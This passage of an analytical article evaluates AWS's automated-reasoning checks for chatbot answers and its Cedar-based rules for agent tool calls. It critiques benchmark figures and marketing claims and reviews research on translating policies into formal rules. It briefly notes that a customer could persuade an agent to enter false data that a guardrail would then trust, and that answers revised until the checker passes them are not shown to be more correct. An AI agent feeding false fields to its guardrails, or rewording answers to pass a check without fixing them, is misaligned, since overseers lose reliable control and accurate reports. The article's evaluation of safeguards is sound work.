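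Each method made 1,689 decisions, judging all 563 items three times. The service used rules that nobody had vetted. In the table, an approval is right if the answer was valid and false if it was not.

| Method | Right approvals (of 1,131) | False approvals (of 558) | "Soundness" | Recall | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 94.4% |
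| Service, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% | 93.2% |
| Service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 92.2% |
| Three model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 92.4% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 92.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 98.7% |

In its strictest setting, the service approved 1.8 per cent of the answers that were not valid and only 14.9 per cent of the valid ones. SelfCheckGPT, which has a model answer several times and looks for inconsistencies, approved far more of both. LINC, which translates problems for a theorem prover, wrongly approved only one answer but failed to formalise 696 of the 1,689 cases.

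Ten false approvals is a small number to base a comparison on. Because each item appears three times, these ten may involve as few as four different answers. The altered answers may also be easier or harder to catch than the mistakes chatbots make. For example, a chatbot might confuse a purchase date with a delivery date, an error that none of the team's edits would produce. An and colleagues list this as a limitation and propose testing on real errors.

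### What "soundness" means here

An and colleagues use "soundness" for a measured rate, not for the logical guarantee:

soundness = 1 − (false approvals) / (all decisions).

By this definition, a checker that approves nothing has 100 per cent soundness, and one that approves everything has about 67 per cent on this benchmark because a third of the answers are not valid.

An and colleagues considered using precision, the share of approvals that are right, instead. They chose their measure because their customers, whose chatbots hold thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. They acknowledge that their measure rewards abstaining, so they also report recall. They argue that a withheld approval is not disastrous, since the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the user to an employee.

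This reasoning is sensible for a chatbot's operator. Given 1,000 answers with the same mix of valid and invalid ones as the benchmark, the service would approve about 106, of which six would be wrong, and withhold approval from 570 valid ones. The operator can plan for six wrong approvals and a long queue of unapproved answers. A customer who receives an answer marked "valid" needs the precision figure, which shows that about one approval in 18 is wrong.

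Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot errs. If 5 per cent of its answers were wrong, the service's false approvals would fall to 0.09 per cent of all decisions, giving it a soundness of 99.9 per cent. But the judge with extended thinking would reach 99.6 per cent, above An and colleagues' 99 per cent target, and would approve almost four times as many valid answers. A shop comparing checkers should therefore look at the false-positive rate and recall separately.

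### What agreement among translators costs

Requiring all three translations to agree, instead of using one, eliminated 17 of 27 false approvals but also 148 of 317 correct ones. Some of the improvement comes from approving fewer answers. Removing the same number of approvals at random would have eliminated about 13 of the false ones, only about four fewer than requiring agreement did.

If the models' errors were independent, agreement should have removed nearly all the false approvals. The ten that remain probably have causes that all three translations share. A mistake in an unvetted rule would be one such cause, since every translation is checked against the same rules. An and colleagues do not break the errors down by cause.

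In its strict setting, the service made 39 fewer false approvals than the judge that used extended thinking, but it missed 453 more valid answers. It is therefore the better choice only if a false approval does at least 12 times as much harm as a missed valid answer. If a false approval does more than 17 times as much harm, the shop would be better off approving nothing, because the service makes one false approval for every 17 correct ones. Between those two ratios, LINC would do better still, though its figures are based on a single false approval. These ratios would change with a different mix of answers or with vetted rules.

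The extracted rules can also help models judge answers. When the team gave three model judges the rules instead of the original document, false approvals fell from 26 to 18 and correct approvals fell from 304 to 259. When the judges had both the rules and the document, false approvals rose to 37 and correct approvals to 358.

### Vetting an airline's refund policy

In a case study, An and colleagues compared two versions of the rules for Ryanair's refund policy, one produced by the service and one that people had spent several person-hours revising. They wrote 62 tests, 44 of which contained valid answers.

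| Rules | Right approvals (of 44) | False approvals (of 18) | "Soundness" | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not vetted | 11 | 2 | 96.8% | 25.0% |
| Vetted | 20 | 0 | 100% | 45.5% |

One fault involved passengers whom the airline had denied boarding. The policy begins with a broad statement that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions in a later section. The service turned the broad statement into a rule without exceptions and the later passage into a separate rule that grants the refund. These rules contradict each other for a passenger who was denied boarding, which led the service to label a correct answer "impossible". It also named the two rules, so the reviewer knew where to look.

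Other problems were in the policy itself. It says passengers may get a refund if the departure is at least five hours late, but doesn't make clear whether this covers people who waited and then flew. No translator can settle that from the text, so someone at the airline has to decide.

The rise in recall is large enough to take seriously, although more than half of the valid answers still went unapproved after vetting. The perfect soundness is much less certain, because it reflects a change from two false approvals to none. A checker that wrongly approves 15 per cent of bad answers would have about a one-in-twenty chance of approving none out of 18. The reviewers also ran some of the tests while revising the rules. About a third of the tests were held out, but An and colleagues do not report separate results for them.

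### Revising answers until they pass

A chatbot can use the service's findings to improve its answers. If a finding is "satisfiable", the scenarios show which missing fact the answer depends on, and the chatbot can add that fact as a condition. For example, "You can have a refund" becomes "You can have a refund if you bought the kettle within the last 30 days". The service also warns when a conclusion would be true regardless of the policy, to prevent empty answers from passing.

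An and colleagues tried this with policies from six businesses, after people had vetted the rules. The share of answers that the service judged valid rose from 9 to 46 per cent after three rounds of revision. Within five rounds, 83 per cent of answers first judged "invalid" and 69 per cent of those first judged "satisfiable" passed, compared with 25 per cent of ambiguous answers and none of those marked "impossible". Fixing the last two kinds usually requires changing the policy's variables or rules, which a chatbot cannot do by rewording its reply.

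The service that gave the feedback also judged the results, so the rise from 9 to 46 per cent does not show that the answers became more correct. The team also compared the service with an outside reference on ConditionalQA, where the share judged valid rose from 10.5 to 23.6 per cent after up to ten rounds. The reference was agreement among three model judges, and the published figures imply that these judges rejected about 43 per cent of the revised answers that the service had approved. But the judges also reject two thirds of valid answers in the main benchmark, so their disagreement is weak evidence against the service.

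The 14 questions that the documents do not answer are a small test with human labels. After revision, the service approved an answer to one of them. The three judges, which gave feedback and verdicts in the same way as the service, approved answers to nine, and each of the other three methods approved answers to all 14. This suggests that the service is less likely than the other methods to approve a made-up answer.

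### Advertised accuracy and customers' reports

AWS describes the service in stronger terms than the experiments support. In the preview announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised verifiable proof that a response is accurate, which holds only if the translation is right. AWS then claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), without defining accuracy or describing a test. It was still advertising 99 per cent in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

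Of the published results, only soundness matches the advertised number. A reader would naturally take "detecting correct responses" to mean recall, which was 14.9 per cent in the benchmark. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.4 per cent. With vetted rules for the airline, recall was 45.5 per cent and accuracy was 61.3 per cent. "Up to" could refer to a favourable case that AWS has not described.

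Customers report savings in time and effort. According to AWS's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* (2026), Amazon's own logistics division cut an engineering review from eight hours to minutes, the carmaker Lucid Motors cut financial forecasting from weeks to under a minute, and another customer, FETG, cut the work of setting up rules by 80 per cent. PwC, the consulting firm that worked with Lucid, gives a similar figure for the time needed to generate a demand forecast in *Faster forecasts to fuel a data-driven future*. None of these numbers measures how many wrong answers the checks caught or let through. Nobody outside Amazon appears to have published a test of the service's accuracy.

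### English rules for agents

AWS also sells a feature called Policy, which sits between an agent and its tools and allows or blocks each call. The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. Each rule permits or forbids an action under stated conditions, and a call goes through only if some rule permits it and none forbids it. In an example from AWS's documentation, an administrator writes in English that an agent named "refund-agent" may process refunds of less than $500, and the system translates this into Cedar.

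Checking an agent's tool calls is easier than checking a chatbot's answers. A tool call already has named fields, such as an amount and an order number, so nobody has to translate English each time the agent acts. Only the rules need translating, and people can review them in advance.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how the service tests translated rules. A language model writes the rule, and a program confirms that the tools and fields it mentions exist. A solver then looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or conflict with one another. It would flag a rule that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". The tests would miss a refund limit of $5,000 that should have been $500, because that rule has none of these faults. AWS claims that the tests significantly improve accuracy but gives no figures.

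The solver can also compare an old version of a rule with a new one. In AWS's example, a discount excludes limited-edition products, and an administrator changes the rule so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The solver finds that the new rule is more permissive, since an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition makes the rule look stricter.

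The agent itself supplies some of the fields. One of AWS's example rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order, and it reads the order date from the agent's tool call. If the agent enters the wrong date, by mistake or because a customer persuaded it to, Cedar will apply the rule correctly but to the wrong date. A shop can avoid this by taking the date from its own order database.

### Outside tests of translation into Cedar

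Researchers outside AWS have measured how well language models write Cedar, though not with AWS's own translator. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) compares generated rules with correct reference versions in 200 cases, using a solver to test whether both permit exactly the same requests. When a model wrote the rules directly, 66 per cent were equivalent to the reference, compared with 89 per cent when it used the paper's system, also called AutoCedar.

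AutoCedar has a reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approve the meaning of each variable and condition before any model writes the final rules. The reviewer sees each one beside the sentence it comes from. The system combines the approved conditions into lower and upper limits on what the rules may permit. A model then proposes a complete set of rules, and the solver rejects it with a counterexample if it falls outside those limits.

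The choice of variables matters most because every later check relies on them. In one example, a musician wants to let her band members download her new album. If the variables record only that someone has the role "band member", the rule will let members of any band download it. Vatsa and colleagues write that no later check can detect this error, so a reviewer has to catch it when approving the variables.

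In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to translate an 88-rule policy for agents that handle simulated medical records into the policy language Cedar. Another team had already coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through the Cedar rules and some extra rules that another model had copied from the earlier team's software.

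On ordinary, harmless tasks, the translated rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which an agent protected by the hand-coded rules tried to write to a record. Mondl and colleagues see this as evidence that their translation covers more of the policy. It may be, since the two rules triggered most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing, which the recorded agents may not have done. But rules that blocked every write would have blocked all 86 runs. The experiment did not measure whether an agent could still do its job under the rules, and Mondl and colleagues warn that developers switch off protections that are too strict.

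Cedar also evaluates each call separately, so it cannot by itself enforce "no refund until a manager approves". InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS has since released Dogwood, a language whose rules can refer to the agent's earlier actions. AWS also offers automatic translation from English into Dogwood. Rules that refer to earlier actions bring back the difficulties of temporal logic, including what "until" should mean when the approval never comes.

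*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which uses a different rule language, also warns that translation from English "carries no formal guarantee". It recommends checking that every requirement in the text has at least one matching rule. This check would catch a missing rule, but not a rule that counts from the wrong date.

### Rules that the service proposes itself

In December 2026, AWS previewed Greenlight, which drafts rules for AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model proposes the rules from business documents, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. A solver flags conflicts, people approve the rules, and software outside the agent enforces them. Companies that plan to use Greenlight include Delta Air Lines and the mortgage-technology firm LoanLogics.

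Rules inferred from logs have the weakness of specification mining: they may permit an agent's bad habits unless a reviewer notices.

A proof about formal rules cannot establish that the rules match what a company meant. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as claiming at the launch that the logic proves "there is no chance of misinterpretation". His colleague Bice was more careful, saying that the proof holds only for the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled, according to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*.

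Greenlight gives reviewers some help in checking what a rule means by showing them, before they accept a change, which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. A shop manager who sees a blocked refund for a kettle bought ten days ago will know that something is wrong without reading any logic. A rule that mistakenly counts the days from delivery would be harder to spot, because it allows refunds it should block, and the manager would have to check the calls it allows.
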